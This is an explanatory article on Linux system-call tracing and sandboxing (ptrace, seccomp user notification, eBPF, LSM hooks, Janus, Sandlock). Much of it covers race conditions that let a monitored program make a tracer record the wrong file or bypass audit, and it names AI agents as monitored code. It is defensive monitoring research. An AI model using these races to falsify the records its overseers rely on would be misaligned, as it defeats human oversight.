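# Pitfalls of system-call interposition for monitoring untrusted code

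## How system-call tracing works

System-call interposition places code between a program and the operating system to observe, change or refuse the program's requests. Security engineers use it to confine untrusted programs and to record what those programs did. An untrusted program might be a document viewer that has just opened a malicious file, a tool from the internet, or code just written by an AI agent (a language model in a program that lets it run commands and use tools over many steps). The record is useful because a program can read or change very little outside its own memory without making a system call. The record's reliability depends on what happens inside the operating system during a call and on the point at which the call is recorded.

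### The boundary between programs and the kernel

The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs with full privileges and controls the disks, the network and the memory. Everything else, from browsers to compilers, runs in user space, where the processor blocks direct access to devices and to other programs' memory. A running program is called a process, and each process has its own address space, a range of memory that is normally private to it. To open a file or start another process, a program has to make a system call. It puts a number that identifies the operation, along with any arguments, into registers (small storage slots in the processor) and executes an instruction that switches the processor into the kernel. The kernel performs or rejects the operation, then returns control to the program.

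An address space is not always private. A process can contain several threads, which are streams of execution that run at the same time and share all of the process's memory. Separate processes can also share a region of memory. So while one thread waits inside the kernel for its call to finish, another thread can change memory that the call refers to.

*A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) assumes that a program can do little harm if its access to the operating system is restricted. The program can therefore be left unrestricted within its own memory. MIT's lecture notes *System call interposition* (2025) add the practical advantages that the system-call boundary already exists and was designed to isolate programs, and that the application does not have to be rewritten. However, system-call tracing does not record pure computation.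 If an attacker corrupts a program's memory, a kernel-level trace may miss the corruption and show only what the program does to files and connections afterwards.

### One file-open call, stage by stage

Suppose a Linux program opens a file called notes.txt. The call passes through six stages.

1. Entry. The program loads the call number and arguments into registers and switches into the kernel. Some arguments are plain numbers, such as a flag that means "read only". The kernel copies those immediately, as Garfinkel, in *Traps and Pitfalls*, explains, so other threads cannot alter them by writing to memory. A file name doesn't fit in a register. The program instead passes a pointer argument, the memory address at which the text of the name begins, and for the moment the text stays in the program's own memory.

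2. Copying the name. The kernel copies the text into a buffer of its own. A comment in the Linux kernel's *linux/fs/namei.c* gives the reasons: fewer races, additional checking and, the programmers hoped, more speed. From here on the kernel works from its copy, and nothing the program does to its own memory changes which name the kernel looks up.

3. Path resolution. The kernel turns the name into a file. A name that begins with a slash starts from the root directory. Any other name starts from the process's current directory, or from a directory that the caller identifies by a file descriptor (the small number by which a process refers to a file or connection it has open). The kernel walks the path one component at a time and follows symbolic links, which are entries that redirect the lookup to another path. Other processes can rearrange the directories during the walk. Brown, in *Pathname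 lookup*, gives the example of a process that looks up "a/b/.." and ends up in "a/c", because another process renamed "a/b" to "a/c/b" in the meantime. The walk normally ends at an inode, the kernel's internal object for a file.

4. The LSM check. The kernel first applies the ordinary ownership and permission rules. If those allow the access, it calls an LSM hook, a point at which a security module such as SELinux can examine the object and refuse. The kernel also checks permissions on each directory it passes through, so stages 3 and 4 overlap in practice.

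5. The operation. The kernel opens the file and enters it in the process's table of open files.

6. Return. The kernel places a result in a register and switches back to user space. On success the result is a new file descriptor, and on failure it is an error code.

Later reads and writes carry the file descriptor but not the file name. Pointer arguments are common, however. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) found in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* that 282 of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14 take at least one pointer into user memory.

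### Where a tracer can attach

A tracer is the component that observes system calls and records them, and it can sit at several points along this path.

The earliest point to trace a call is before stage 1. Most programs make system calls through functions in a shared library. Anyone can replace such a function with a wrapper that records the call's name and arguments and then makes the real call. This is a convenient place to observe the program's requests, but it works only for cooperative programs. Goldberg and colleagues point out that a hostile program can skip the library and make the system call directly.

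At stage 1, Linux runs four hooks in a fixed order: ptrace, seccomp, the tracepoint where eBPF programs attach, and audit. Debian's *syscall-common.c*, a copy of the kernel's entry code, shows this order. The kernel's programmers put seccomp after ptrace so that it would catch any change a tracer had made to the call. A call that seccomp refuses never reaches the eBPF entry tracepoint or the audit entry hook, so the attempt may be missing from both logs unless the administrator configures seccomp to log it.

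The oldest of these facilities is ptrace, which programmers mostly use for debugging. One process attaches to another, and the kernel stops the second process on entry to and exit from each system call. During a stop, the tracer can read and change the other process's registers and memory, so it can collect the arguments at stage 1 and the result at stage 6. According to the Linux manual page *ptrace(2)*, attachment is per thread, so attaching to one thread of a process does not cover the others. The repeated stops and switches between processes make ptrace slow. Houssel and colleagues found no alternative to it in restricted settings such as serverless containers, where the customer has no access to the host.

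Seccomp filters are small programs that the kernel runs on each system call to decide whether to kill the process, return an error, log the call, notify another process or let the call through. A filter receives the call number and the raw argument values. It cannot follow pointers, so for an open call it gets the address of the file name but not the name itself. This restriction is deliberate, since changes to a program's memory cannot mislead a filter that never reads it. It also limits what filters can do, and the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* describes them as a tool for building sandboxes, not as a sandbox.

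Seccomp user notification lets a supervisor process obtain the missing name. The filter passes the call to the supervisor, the kernel suspends the calling thread, and the supervisor reads the name from the program's memory. But the Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* rules out using this mechanism to enforce a security policy, because the memory may change after the supervisor reads it and before stage 2.

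At stage 1, the audit subsystem takes the call number and the first four raw arguments, as the entry code in the Linux kernel shows. At stage 2, the kernel gives it the copied file name. The kernel goes on to use this same copy, which gives the audit subsystem an advantage over tools that read the name at entry. The audit daemon, auditd, then receives the finished records and writes them to a log.

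An administrator can use eBPF to load small programs into the kernel, which verifies each one before it runs. At system-call entry, an eBPF program can read the registers and, through the pointers in them, the traced program's memory. At exit, it can read the return value. Recording only the calls that succeeded requires eBPF programs at both entry and exit, and Houssel and colleagues found that this roughly doubles the work per event.

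LSM hooks sit deepest, at stage 4, after the kernel has copied the name and resolved the path. A program there can access the file object itself. Security modules attach at this point, and since Linux 5.7 eBPF programs can too. Houssel and colleagues prefer it for security records. If the eBPF program comes last in the chain of modules, it runs only for operations that all the other modules allowed, and a single attachment yields both the arguments and the verdict. However, several system calls can lead to the same hook, so the record doesn't show which one was used. An attempt that fails on plain file permissions never reaches the hook, and an operation that passes the hook can still fail at stage 5.

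### Janus

Interposition as a way to confine untrusted programs owes a lot to Janus, the system that Goldberg and colleagues built at the University of California, Berkeley. Web browsers of the time passed downloaded documents to helper programs such as ghostscript, a PostScript interpreter with more than 60,000 lines of C. PostScript is a full programming language, and older versions of ghostscript let a malicious document start processes and read or write the user's files. The group thought rewriting every helper was unrealistic. They also decided against changing the kernel, because they thought few people would install a modified one and a bug in it could expose the whole machine.

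Janus ran as an ordinary process that watched the helper through the Solaris debugging interface. When the helper attempted a sensitive call, Solaris suspended the helper and woke Janus, which checked the call and its arguments against a policy and then let the call proceed or aborted it. A sensitive call failed unless the policy explicitly allowed it. Janus ignored reads and writes because they need a file descriptor, and the program could get a useful one only through a call that Janus did check, such as open. Leaving these most frequent calls untraced also reduced overhead, and in tests neither ghostscript nor a video player slowed significantly. The implementation was about 2,100 lines long.

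Garfinkel describes a later version of Janus, rebuilt for Linux. An earlier Linux version relied on ptrace, which proved poorly suited to confining hostile programs. The new version has a small kernel module, mod_janus, and a user-space program, janus, that holds the policy. When a confined program calls open, a hook at stage 1 diverts the call to mod_janus. The module puts the program to sleep and notifies janus, which fetches the call's details from the module and returns a decision. The kernel then resumes the call or returns an error to the program.

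The MIT notes call this split between kernel and user space a common design pattern. The kernel part can access kernel state that ordinary processes cannot, and the user-space part is easier to write and does less damage when it has bugs. Linux, Windows and macOS have since built sandboxing support into the kernel, so the original reluctance to modify the kernel is largely outdated.

### Refusing a call and recording it

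Janus is a sandbox: it can refuse a call. A passive tracer can only record one. (The mechanism doesn't settle which of the two a tool is. A ptrace-based tool has the power to interfere with every call, and the common Linux utility strace uses ptrace merely to print them.)

A tool that only records system calls never has to decide in time whether to allow one, and it never breaks the program it observes, so its job may seem easier than a sandbox's. Refusing a call can break a program. Garfinkel found several common FreeBSD services that tried to give up administrator privileges and carried on without checking whether the attempt had worked. A sandbox that denied the request would have left the service running with those privileges, making it more dangerous than it was without the sandbox.

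Garfinkel nevertheless thinks the passive case is "in some ways more difficult". A sandbox can refuse the calls that would make other calls hard to interpret. Janus, for instance, did not support multithreaded programs, because threads that share memory and open files undermined its checks. A passive tracer can't refuse calls, so it has to interpret whatever the program's threads do. Heavy load is also harder to handle passively. A program under Janus sleeps until the policy process returns a decision, so a flood of sensitive calls slows the program down, but every call is still examined. A tracer that lets the program run on has to keep up or lose events. Garfinkel also suspects that users will accept a slower machine more readily for confinement than for the mere chance of detecting an intruder.

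This argument is based on design rather than measurement. Garfinkel had built a sandbox, not an intrusion detector, and hoped someone would do a comparable study of a real detector. Still, the reasoning about interpretation and load doesn't depend on the details of Janus, so it also applies to tracers that use newer mechanisms such as eBPF.

### Four questions to ask of a trace

Much research using system-call records takes their quality for granted. Houssel and colleagues reviewed earlier surveys of provenance systems, which turn such records into graphs that link processes, files and connections. Those surveys largely assumed that the underlying layer records every event accurately. Four questions help test that assumption.

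1. Does the trace record the data the kernel used? A tracer that reads a file name at stage 1 reads the program's memory, and the kernel reads the same memory again at stage 2. The two readings nearly always agree in ordinary software. Nothing guarantees it when another thread can write to that memory.

2. Does it show the effect? The MIT notes give some compact examples of the problem. What the file name "x" refers to depends on the current directory, and what descriptor 5 refers to depends on the process's table of open files. Neither fact is among the call's arguments. Nor do the arguments reveal whether the call succeeded.

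3. Does it cover all activity? A log of every open call would still miss some new files. Garfinkel mentions core dumps, the memory snapshots that the kernel itself writes to disk when a program crashes.

4. Does it survive heavy load? An event that the tracer dropped and an event that never happened look the same in a log, so nobody can estimate the loss from the log alone. Houssel and colleagues got around this by running workloads in which they knew the true number of events beforehand, for example 50,000 process creations, and counting how many reached the record.

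## Races between what the tracer reads and what the kernel uses

If a file name in the program's memory changes after the tracer reads it but before the kernel does, the log shows one name and the kernel uses another. This is called a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race.

### One call, two readings

A race occurs when the tracer reads a value that the kernel needs for a system call, and another thread or process changes that value before the kernel reads it. The kernel then acts on the new value.

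Garfinkel defines the race for a sandbox. It occurs when the sandbox approves an operation that depends on "mutable shared state", meaning information that something other than the calling thread can change, and that state changes after the approval. The operating system then performs an operation that the sandbox never approved. A passive tracer logs operations instead of approving them, so the same race can make its log differ from what the operating system did.

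In this example, a program has two threads that share memory, and one address in that memory at first holds the name A.

| Step | Event | Name in memory | Name in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thread 1 asks the kernel to open the file named at the address | A | none yet |
| 2 | The tracer reads the name and logs it | A | A |
| 3 | Thread 2 writes another name at the same address | B | A |
| 4 | The kernel copies the name and opens that file | B | A |
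| 5 | The kernel returns a file descriptor, and the tracer logs a success | B | A |

The program opened file B, but the log now contains a complete and well-formed entry for opening file A, which may not exist. Recording the result as well as the arguments doesn't help, because the success in step 5 came from opening B.

The length of the gap between the two readings depends on the tracer's design. Ptrace and seccomp user notification hold up the calling thread while a separate process inspects the call, but the program's other threads can keep running. An eBPF program reads the memory from inside the kernel without waiting for another process, so its gap is shorter, but races are still possible. Trail of Bits' *Pitfalls of relying on eBPF for security monitoring (and some solutions)* (2023) lists these races as a serious concern because eBPF programs run at the same time as code on other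 processor cores and have no reliable way to lock the data they read. A short gap is also weak protection against a hostile program because an attacker can lengthen it, as Houssel and colleagues point out.

An eBPF tracer can't always read a file name on entry to a system call, because the kernel sometimes moves memory that a program has not used recently to disk, and an eBPF program cannot bring it back. Trail of Bits recommends saving the pointer on entry and reading the name after the kernel has used it, when it is almost certainly in memory again. But if the tracer still reads from the program's memory, another thread may have overwritten the name by then, and the log will show a different file from the one the kernel opened. With some calls, the tracer can't wait until the end. For example, execve, which starts a new program, replaces the whole memory of the process, including the original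 arguments, before it completes.

The order of entries in a log may not show what happened either. Garfinkel notes that calls do not necessarily complete in the order programs make them. Suppose a log shows one process opening a file through a link and another replacing that link at about the same time. Even if both entries are accurate, the order in which the calls were made doesn't establish which version of the link the kernel followed.

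### How a careless program causes a mismatch

These races can also happen by accident. Suppose a programmer writes a backup tool that keeps the current file's name in a single buffer, then adds a second worker thread and forgets to give it its own buffer. One thread puts "accounts" in the buffer and asks the kernel to open it. The other thread then writes "photos" into the same buffer.

The log's contents depend on when the second thread writes. If it writes before the tracer reads the name, the tracer and the kernel both get "photos", and the log correctly shows the tool opening the wrong file. If it writes after the kernel has copied the name, both get "accounts" and nothing goes wrong. The log is false only if the write falls between the two reads, so this bug will usually leave an accurate record and occasionally a false one, depending on how the operating system schedules the threads.

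The false entries are also the least helpful for finding the bug. They show the tool opening "accounts", as the programmer intended, even though the backup contains the wrong data, so an engineer who trusts the log will look for the fault somewhere else. An investigator who discovers the mismatch from other evidence can't conclude from it alone that anyone meant to deceive the tracer.

### Plain numbers and pointers

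Plain numeric arguments are safe from this race because the kernel saves a thread's registers as soon as the thread enters a system call. However, Garfinkel mentions that a process can alter the saved values through ptrace or another tracing interface.

A pointer is passed in a register, so the tracer and the kernel agree on the address, but they may read different data there. In Linux, the code for each system call copies the data it needs shortly before using it, rather than relying on a general step that copies everything on entry. Until that copy is made, the program can change the data.

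Some calls involve several layers of pointers. The arguments to execve include the name of the program to start and a pointer to a list of further pointers, one for each word of the command line. To log the whole command line, a tracer has to read the list and then every word on it, and the kernel separately does the same. If the program name, the list or any of the words changes between the tracer's read and the kernel's, the logged command can differ from the one that ran. This matters because the command line is often what an investigator most wants to see.

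A race on data in memory can occur only if something other than the calling thread can write to that data during the call. Garfinkel lists the ways this can happen on Linux: threads that share an address space, memory regions that processes share explicitly, files mapped into memory, and debugging interfaces that let one process write to another's memory. Browsers, databases and many language runtimes now routinely start threads, so Garfinkel's 2003 observation that relatively few Linux applications used several threads is no longer a safe assumption.

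### What can change during a call

Garfinkel describes five races, which differ in what changes between the tracer's reading and the kernel's: the argument in memory, the file system, or state that the program's threads share. A tracer protected against one kind can still be exposed to the others.

#### Argument memory

In an argument race, the text or structure that a pointer refers to changes after the tracer reads it and before the kernel uses it, as in the example with files A and B. The main cases are file names and socket addresses, which identify the other end of a network connection. The race disappears if the tracer and the kernel work from one protected copy of the argument.

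#### The file system

A path can refer to one file when the tracer checks it and another when the kernel uses it, even if the path itself stays the same. In a symbolic link race, the call names a link whose target changes between the check and the use. In a relative path race, the path goes up from a starting directory using ".." (the parent directory). If another process moves the starting directory elsewhere in the tree after the tracer's check, the same path leads to a different place.

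A separate process can cause these races without threads or shared memory if it has permission to change the link or rename the directory. Copying the argument does not help, because the name in the log is already the one the kernel used. Resolving the full path, free of links, before the call proceeds does not help either, because any directory along that path can change afterwards. Garfinkel attributes the failure of such schemes to other processes continuing to run.

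A tracer that logs only the literal text of a name, x, correctly records that the program asked for x. The error comes when the tracer, or an analyst working later, resolves x to a particular file using a different file system state from the one the kernel used.

Ordinary programmers run into the same problem. Linux man-pages' *openat(2)* gives it as a reason for openat, a variant of open added in Linux 2.6.16. Part of the path given to open can change while the call is running. With openat, a program can first open the directory it wants and then look up names relative to it, so changes higher up the path no longer affect the lookup.

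Moving the tracer into the kernel doesn't automatically remove these races. The kernel keeps a structure called a dentry for each file name it has looked up, and it often modifies dentries while holding a lock that stops other kernel code from accessing them. Trail of Bits points out that an eBPF program cannot take this lock, so it may read a dentry while the kernel is changing it. Sometimes the only sign of a bad read is an error code from the function that reads the memory. It therefore matters where the eBPF program is attached, and for data that comes from the monitored program, a good place is just after the kernel has copied it.

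#### State shared by threads

Threads on Linux can share a current directory. If one thread asks to open "notes.txt" and another changes the current directory before the kernel looks the name up, the kernel opens the notes.txt in the new directory, even though the text in memory and the file system are unchanged. A similar race arises when threads share a root directory. Garfinkel classifies these races separately because the information that changes belongs to the process, not the file system.

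Careless programs can do this too. The GNU C Library manual describes changing the working directory with fchdir as not thread-safe. The other reason the Linux man-pages give for openat is that it lets each thread have, in effect, its own working directory.

The table of open files is the other piece of shared state, and it qualifies what I have said so far about plain numbers.

A file descriptor is passed in a register, so the tracer and the kernel read the same number, but it may refer to a different object by the time the kernel uses it. Another thread can close the descriptor after the tracer checks it, then open a file or connection that receives the same number. Garfinkel gives the example of a policy that lets a program accept traffic on a certain port only over TCP. After Janus checks that the descriptor refers to a TCP socket, another thread replaces it with a UDP socket, which the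 kernel then binds to the port.

Programs can easily mix up file descriptors by accident because Linux always assigns the lowest unused descriptor number. Fedora's *File Descriptor Management* explains that numbers are reused very quickly in a program that constantly opens and closes files, and that threads that do not coordinate will read from or write to the wrong file. Arch Linux's manual page for close also advises against closing a descriptor that another thread may be using, and mentions "obscure race conditions". A tracer that remembers which file each number stood for can then attribute a write to a file that the program had already closed.

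### How many system calls are exposed

Houssel and colleagues counted the system calls that take a pointer into user memory, both in all of Linux 6.14 and among the calls that appear in the attack signatures of Falco and Tracee, two open-source security monitors for Linux. An attack signature is a rule that raises an alert when recorded activity matches a known pattern.

| Set of system calls | Calls with a pointer into user memory | Pointer to a file name or handle | Pointer to a socket address |
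|---|---|---|---|
| All of Linux 6.14 | 282 of 407 (69%) | 96 | 8 |
| Falco signatures | 30 of 41 (73%) | 20 | 5 |
| Tracee signatures | 14 of 19 (74%) | 9 | 1 |

Although the percentages in the second column are similar, the exposure is concentrated in the calls that matter most for detecting attacks. Investigators need file names and socket addresses to tell what a program touched. Most other pointers in Linux calls lead to data buffers or call-specific options, which security tools rarely record. At most 104 of the 407 Linux calls (about a quarter) take a pointer to a file name or socket address, compared with 25 of the 41 calls in Falco's signatures (61%) and 10 of the 19 in Tracee's (53%).

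The count is better understood as an upper limit for argument races, because Houssel and colleagues treat every call with such a pointer as vulnerable, and some of these pointers carry data from the kernel to the program. When a program accepts a network connection, for example, the kernel writes the connecting party's address to the memory the pointer refers to. A later change to that memory can mislead a tracer that reads it, but it can't alter the connection. The counts also describe the system calls named in the signatures, and a tool that observes the same operation at an LSM hook, after the kernel has copied the arguments, avoids the argument race. Tracee uses LSM hooks for some of its events.

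A call without a pointer can still be unsafe. Eleven of the calls in Falco's signatures take no pointer into user memory, but six of those take a file descriptor and so remain exposed to races over the table of open files, which the count does not include.

### The warning about seccomp user notification

Seccomp user notification makes the race unusually easy to see. While the calling thread waits, the supervisor process reads the file name from the program's memory and then replies. It can supply a result for the program, in which case the kernel never runs the call, or, since Linux 5.5, it can tell the kernel to continue with the call.

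When the supervisor answers "continue", the kernel resumes the program's original call, which may no longer match what the supervisor inspected. The kernel never receives the supervisor's copy of the file name, so it follows the original pointer and copies whatever is at that address when the call resumes. Any other thread in the program can change the name there while the supervisor is inspecting its copy.

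Christian Brauner, the kernel developer who proposed the continue option, acknowledged the race from the start. In a comment in the patch (archived by Openwall, 2019), Brauner described the race as inherent and attributed it to arguments passed as pointers. After a report from Jann Horn, Brauner and Kees Cook helped write the stronger warning in the Linux manual page against using the mechanism for security policy.

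A supervisor can reliably refuse a call, since the kernel does not run a call that the supervisor has answered itself. Allowing a call can be unsafe, however. A policy that allows file A and forbids file B fails if a program can present A for inspection and swap in B before the kernel resumes. In a discussion of the patch, Brauner (2019), in *seccomp*, ruled out using a supervisor to deny calls that would otherwise succeed. That would be enforcing security policy, which the notifier can't do in general.

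The Linux kernel documentation recommends that a supervisor copy all the arguments into its own memory before making any decision. This guarantees that the decision rests on one fixed set of values, which is enough if the supervisor then carries out the operation itself using its copy. If the supervisor instead tells the kernel to continue, the kernel reads the program's memory again and the copy has no effect.

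Two kinds of use remain sound. In the first, the supervisor performs the operation on the program's behalf. The Linux manual page gives the example of a container (an isolated group of processes) that lacks the privilege to mount a disk. A more privileged container manager can intercept the request and, if it is acceptable, mount the disk itself. For calls that should produce a file descriptor, the manager can open the file and, since Linux 5.9, place the descriptor directly in the program's table of open files.

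In the second case, the supervisor lets the call continue because something else will stop it if it turns dangerous. For example, a container manager may let a process mount a temporary file system that exists only in memory, and can tell the kernel to proceed with the request. If another thread changes the request into one for a disk, the kernel applies its usual permission checks and refuses, as it would without the manager. Launchpad's *seccomp* describes a similar case, in which container managers intercept mknod, a call that can create device files. The kernel refuses this operation inside those containers by default, and the supervisor grants exceptions.

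Even a supervisor that performs operations itself has to guard against stale data. A signal, which interrupts a process, can make the program abandon its call while the supervisor is still working. If the program then reuses the memory that held the file name, the supervisor reads whatever bytes are there now and may try to mount them as if they were a path. The program may also exit, and the kernel may give its process ID to a new process, whose memory the supervisor then reads by mistake. Both problems can occur without an attacker. According to the manual, the supervisor should check with the kernel, after each read and before using the result, that the original call is still waiting. A newer option makes the program ignore all but fatal signals once the supervisor has received the notification. But another thread can change the arguments of a call that is still waiting, so this check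 does not make it safe to inspect a name and then let the call continue.

The same limit applies to a supervisor that only logs each file name and lets every call continue. It enforces no policy and breaks no rule in the manual, but its log can still contain the wrong file name.

### Wrong access and false records

Robert Watson of the University of Cambridge showed that such races were exploitable in three system-call wrappers, Systrace, GSWTK and CerbNG (Light Blue Touchpaper, *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, 2007). Watson's abstract lists two consequences, privilege escalation and audit bypass, which correspond to the two jobs interposition can do, restricting code and recording what it does.

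When a sandbox loses the race, the program immediately gets access that the policy forbids. A passive tracer in the same situation records the wrong file, but the program gains no extra access. The kernel still applies its normal permission checks to the file it opens, and the program could have opened that file without the tracer present.

A false entry records that the program opened A, which it did not, and omits that it opened B. A signature that matches B's name raises no alert. A later search for every process that opened B misses this one, while a search for A wrongly includes it.

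A false entry is also harder to notice than a missing one. Houssel and colleagues measured lost events by running a known number of operations, but this method can't reveal a race, because every operation still produces an entry. If a test program opens 50,000 files and the tracer records the wrong name for ten of them, the log contains 50,000 entries and the measured loss is zero. To find the ten, the tester would have to compare each logged name with the file the kernel opened.

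A wrong path in the log can cause errors in later analysis. A tool that builds a provenance graph must use the logged open call to determine which file a later read or write used. Suppose the program opens B while the log records A, then reads the contents and sends them over the network. Even if the entries for the read and the network transfer are accurate, the graph will show the contents of A leaving the machine, and an investigator who relies on it will assess the wrong leak.

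## Copying arguments to a safe place

A tracer is safe from argument races if it and the kernel use the same copy of each argument and the traced program cannot change that copy. Copying the arguments into the tracer's own memory is not enough, because the kernel still reads the original. Wang (2026), in *[RFC PATCH 0/3] seccomp*, a proposed change to Linux, gives this as the reason a second copy does not help a seccomp supervisor.

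Wang also rules out pinning the memory that holds the argument. Pinning stops the kernel from moving a page, but the program can still write to it, and Linux has no operation that freezes a page's contents.

Garfinkel describes two approaches that do meet both conditions. The tracer can move the arguments somewhere safe, or leave them in place and prevent anything else from writing there.

### A buffer inside the kernel

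When Janus's kernel module, mod_janus, intercepted a call, it checked a table to see whether any of the arguments were in the program's memory. If so, it copied them into a kernel buffer reserved for the calling thread and changed the pointers in the thread's saved registers to point to that buffer. It also set a flag that allowed the call to take its arguments from kernel memory. The policy program then read the arguments from the buffer, and the kernel used the same copy when it carried out the call.

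The main attraction of this design is that it is easy to verify, because no untrusted process can write to a kernel buffer, however many threads it has. Threads also share open files and a current directory, which this buffer does not protect. The design required extra kernel code. mod_janus had well under 2,000 lines, and argument copying took up about a quarter of them, or fewer than 500. Most of the relevant arguments were path names or socket addresses, and supporting another call mostly meant adding a line to the table.

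Garfinkel was more worried about the flag. The kernel normally reads system-call arguments from user memory, which stops a program from passing a kernel address and having the kernel use its own private data. Janus had to use the flag to lift this restriction for the calls it handled. If mod_janus then failed to redirect a pointer, the program might gain access to kernel memory, so a bug in the monitor would create a security hole in the operating system. This mistake is easier to make when arguments contain further pointers, which the module must also redirect. The table helped by keeping the copying code in one place, where a reviewer could check it. Garfinkel's group also considered letting the user-space half of Janus control the copying, but decided that this would give too much power to an unprivileged process.

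Wang proposed a similar design for Linux in May 2026, intended for Sandlock, a sandbox that confines AI agents without needing administrator privileges. Sandlock's operator may want to allow only files below a certain directory, or only programs on an approved list, and both rules depend on text in the agent's memory. Under Wang's proposal, the kernel would copy the arguments when the supervisor made its decision, and the call would later use that copy. This would add no copying overall, because the kernel must copy the arguments at some point anyway.

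However, each part of the kernel that fetches arguments would first have to check for a saved copy. Brauner (2026), in *[RFC PATCH 1/3] seccomp* rejected such a check in the path-lookup code as "not acceptable at all". The reply in *[RFC PATCH 1/3] seccomp* conceded that the approach would not scale. Changing how calls obtain their arguments could be practical in a small research module, but the maintainers of Linux would have to support the change in every subsystem it touched.

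### Read-only memory in the program

The safe copy can also be in the traced program's own address space, provided the program can't write to it. Earlier versions of Janus made the program create a read-only region when monitoring began, and copied arguments there before checking them. This needed much less kernel code. But a program can normally change the permissions on its own memory or replace one region with another, so Janus had to watch every call that could do this. Garfinkel's group abandoned the design because they doubted its security and speed. Another tool, Subterfugue, did the same copying using only ptrace, which made it prohibitively slow.

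Jain and Sekar, in *User-Level Infrastructure for System Call Interposition*, tried to do without protected memory. Their monitor can place an argument at a random position on the program's stack, the region that holds its temporary data. Another thread could still change the argument, but it would have to find it first, which would probably take much longer than the gap between the check and the use. Jain and Sekar considered the remaining risk negligible, but acknowledged that a user-level tool can probably never guarantee safety and that, without help from the kernel, a successful change may go undetected.

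Wang's later proposal returns to read-only memory and has the kernel enforce it. Wang (2026), in *[PATCH v7 0/8] seccomp*, describes a version posted in July in which the supervisor writes the arguments to a block of memory and seals it against further writing. The kernel maps this block into the program's address space, and the program cannot remove, replace or unlock it. The supervisor then redirects the call's pointers to the block and lets the call continue. Before running the call, the kernel checks that all the data behind each redirected pointer lies within the sealed block. After the call, it restores the program's original registers. The program doesn't have to cooperate, so the method can work on old software and on code that the supervisor's author has never seen.

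This approach avoids the flag that worried Garfinkel, because the arguments remain in user memory. But it is a large change. Version 7 touches 69 files and adds about 3,000 lines, roughly half of them tests. Many of the files changed only because the kernel's code for choosing a free address assumed that a process was mapping memory for itself. According to Wang's documentation for an earlier version, *[PATCH v5 6/7] docs/seccomp* (2026), the supervisor can redirect only pointers to data that the kernel reads, and it cannot substitute a different system call.

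### Checking that the memory is private

If nothing except the calling thread and the monitor can write to an argument, the tracer can leave it in place. An argument passes Garfinkel's test for this only if it isn't shared in any of the ways described earlier, including through threads and debugging interfaces.

A monitor can inspect a program's memory regions through /proc, the directory where Linux publishes information about processes. A region listed there as private may still be unsafe if it maps a file, because the program may not get its own copy of a page until it writes to that page. Until then, changes to the file can appear in the program's memory. The monitor can force a separate copy by reading the argument and writing the same bytes back.

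This approach requires no kernel changes and little code, but the monitor has to forbid threads and most forms of shared memory. Because so many applications now use threads, this restriction would exclude much ordinary software.

### Having a trusted process perform the operation

The program can also hand the whole operation to a trusted process, called a proxy. The proxy copies the request into its own memory, checks it, opens the file and passes back the result. The kernel reads the file name from the proxy's memory, so the check and the operation use the same text. A seccomp supervisor that opens a file on a program's behalf works this way. Garfinkel reported promising early experiments in which replacement library functions sent file requests to a proxy. These functions did not have to be trustworthy, because the monitor refused any file access that bypassed the proxy.

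Because the proxy is a different process from the program, it can resolve the same path name differently. A name can depend on the caller's current directory and root directory, and some names refer to the caller itself. For example, /proc/self refers to whichever process looks it up, so a proxy that opens a path beginning with /proc/self gets its own information. Garfinkel's group had this problem when an early version of Janus resolved path names in its user-space half. For every call it takes over, the proxy therefore has to reproduce enough of the program's circumstances to give the result that the kernel would have given.

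Wang tried having the kernel do this. In *[RFC PATCH v2 0/3] seccomp*, the supervisor describes a substitute call, and the kernel performs it from its own buffer and returns the result to the program. This version took about 540 lines, compared with about 1,000 for the first, and did not change the file and network code. But the kernel needed a separate routine for each operation, and the proposal included routines only for opening a file, binding a socket and writing data. Wang dropped the design in the next version and redirected the real call instead.

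### Reading at an LSM hook

A passive tracer can avoid all this by reading the arguments at an LSM hook. By then the kernel has made its own copy of the file name or socket address, so later changes by the program have no effect.

The protection comes from the hook's position, not from anything special about LSM programs. Houssel and colleagues consider other types of eBPF program vulnerable when attached to system calls, but they also attached those types to the kernel functions that call the hooks, where the same data is available. A tracer at an LSM hook also has to read the kernel's copy. If it saves the monitored program's original pointer and reads from that address instead, the race is possible again.

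| Where the tracer reads | Source of the argument text | Exposed to an argument race? | What the record lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-call entry | The program's memory, before the kernel copies it | Yes | Whether the call succeeded |
| System-call exit | The program's memory, after the kernel has copied it | Yes, because the text may have changed since | The original arguments of a successful execve |
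| LSM hook | The kernel's own copy | Resistant | Which system call the program made, and whether a later step failed |

Combining the arguments from entry with the result from exit fills in the missing result but leaves the arguments exposed.

Reading arguments at the LSM hook doesn't have to take more processor time than reading them at system-call entry. On a workload that created 50,000 files, Houssel and colleagues found that their lowest-overhead tracer at system-call entry added 8.12% to processor time, while the LSM program added 7.27% and also recorded the verdict. The workload opened each file a second time to read it, so the system-call tracer had to examine 100,000 open calls to find the 50,000 that created files. The LSM hook they chose runs only when a file is created. On a network workload, the LSM program added slightly more, 0.89% against 0.76%, but the lower figure excludes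 the second program needed at exit to record the outcome.

The drawback is that an LSM hook observes a security decision, and several system calls can lead to the same kind of decision. In the file test, Houssel and colleagues had to trace creat, open, openat and openat2 to catch at the system-call level what one hook caught. A single hook is convenient for an investigator who wants a list of new files, but it is a problem for one who needs to know which call the program made or wants to compare the log with a list of expected calls.

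Sekar, Kimm and Aich ran into this problem in *eAudit* when they measured how many events existing tools lost. Two of the tools, CamFlow and ProvBPF, build provenance graphs from LSM events, and not every system call had a recognisable counterpart in their logs. The group could compare only certain operations, such as starting a program and creating or deleting a file.

The hooks also don't cover everything. Linux 6.14 has 265 hooks and 407 system calls, although fewer hooks can be enough when several calls share one. Houssel and colleagues cite an analysis of Linux 4.3 that found some data paths had no hook, including certain operations on pipes, which carry data between processes. Kernel developers have since added some of the missing hooks. CamFlow's developers patched the kernel to add more, which ties the tool to particular kernel versions.

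Some systems do not let eBPF programs use LSM hooks. Sekar and colleagues found that using them on Ubuntu required rebuilding the kernel with non-default options. They suspect the hooks are off by default because an LSM program can refuse operations, so a mistake in one can break the system. Their own tracer, eAudit, instead records system calls at entry and exit so that it can run on ordinary Linux installations, but this leaves its file names and socket addresses open to the races that an LSM hook would avoid.

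### A fixed name can still lead to a different file

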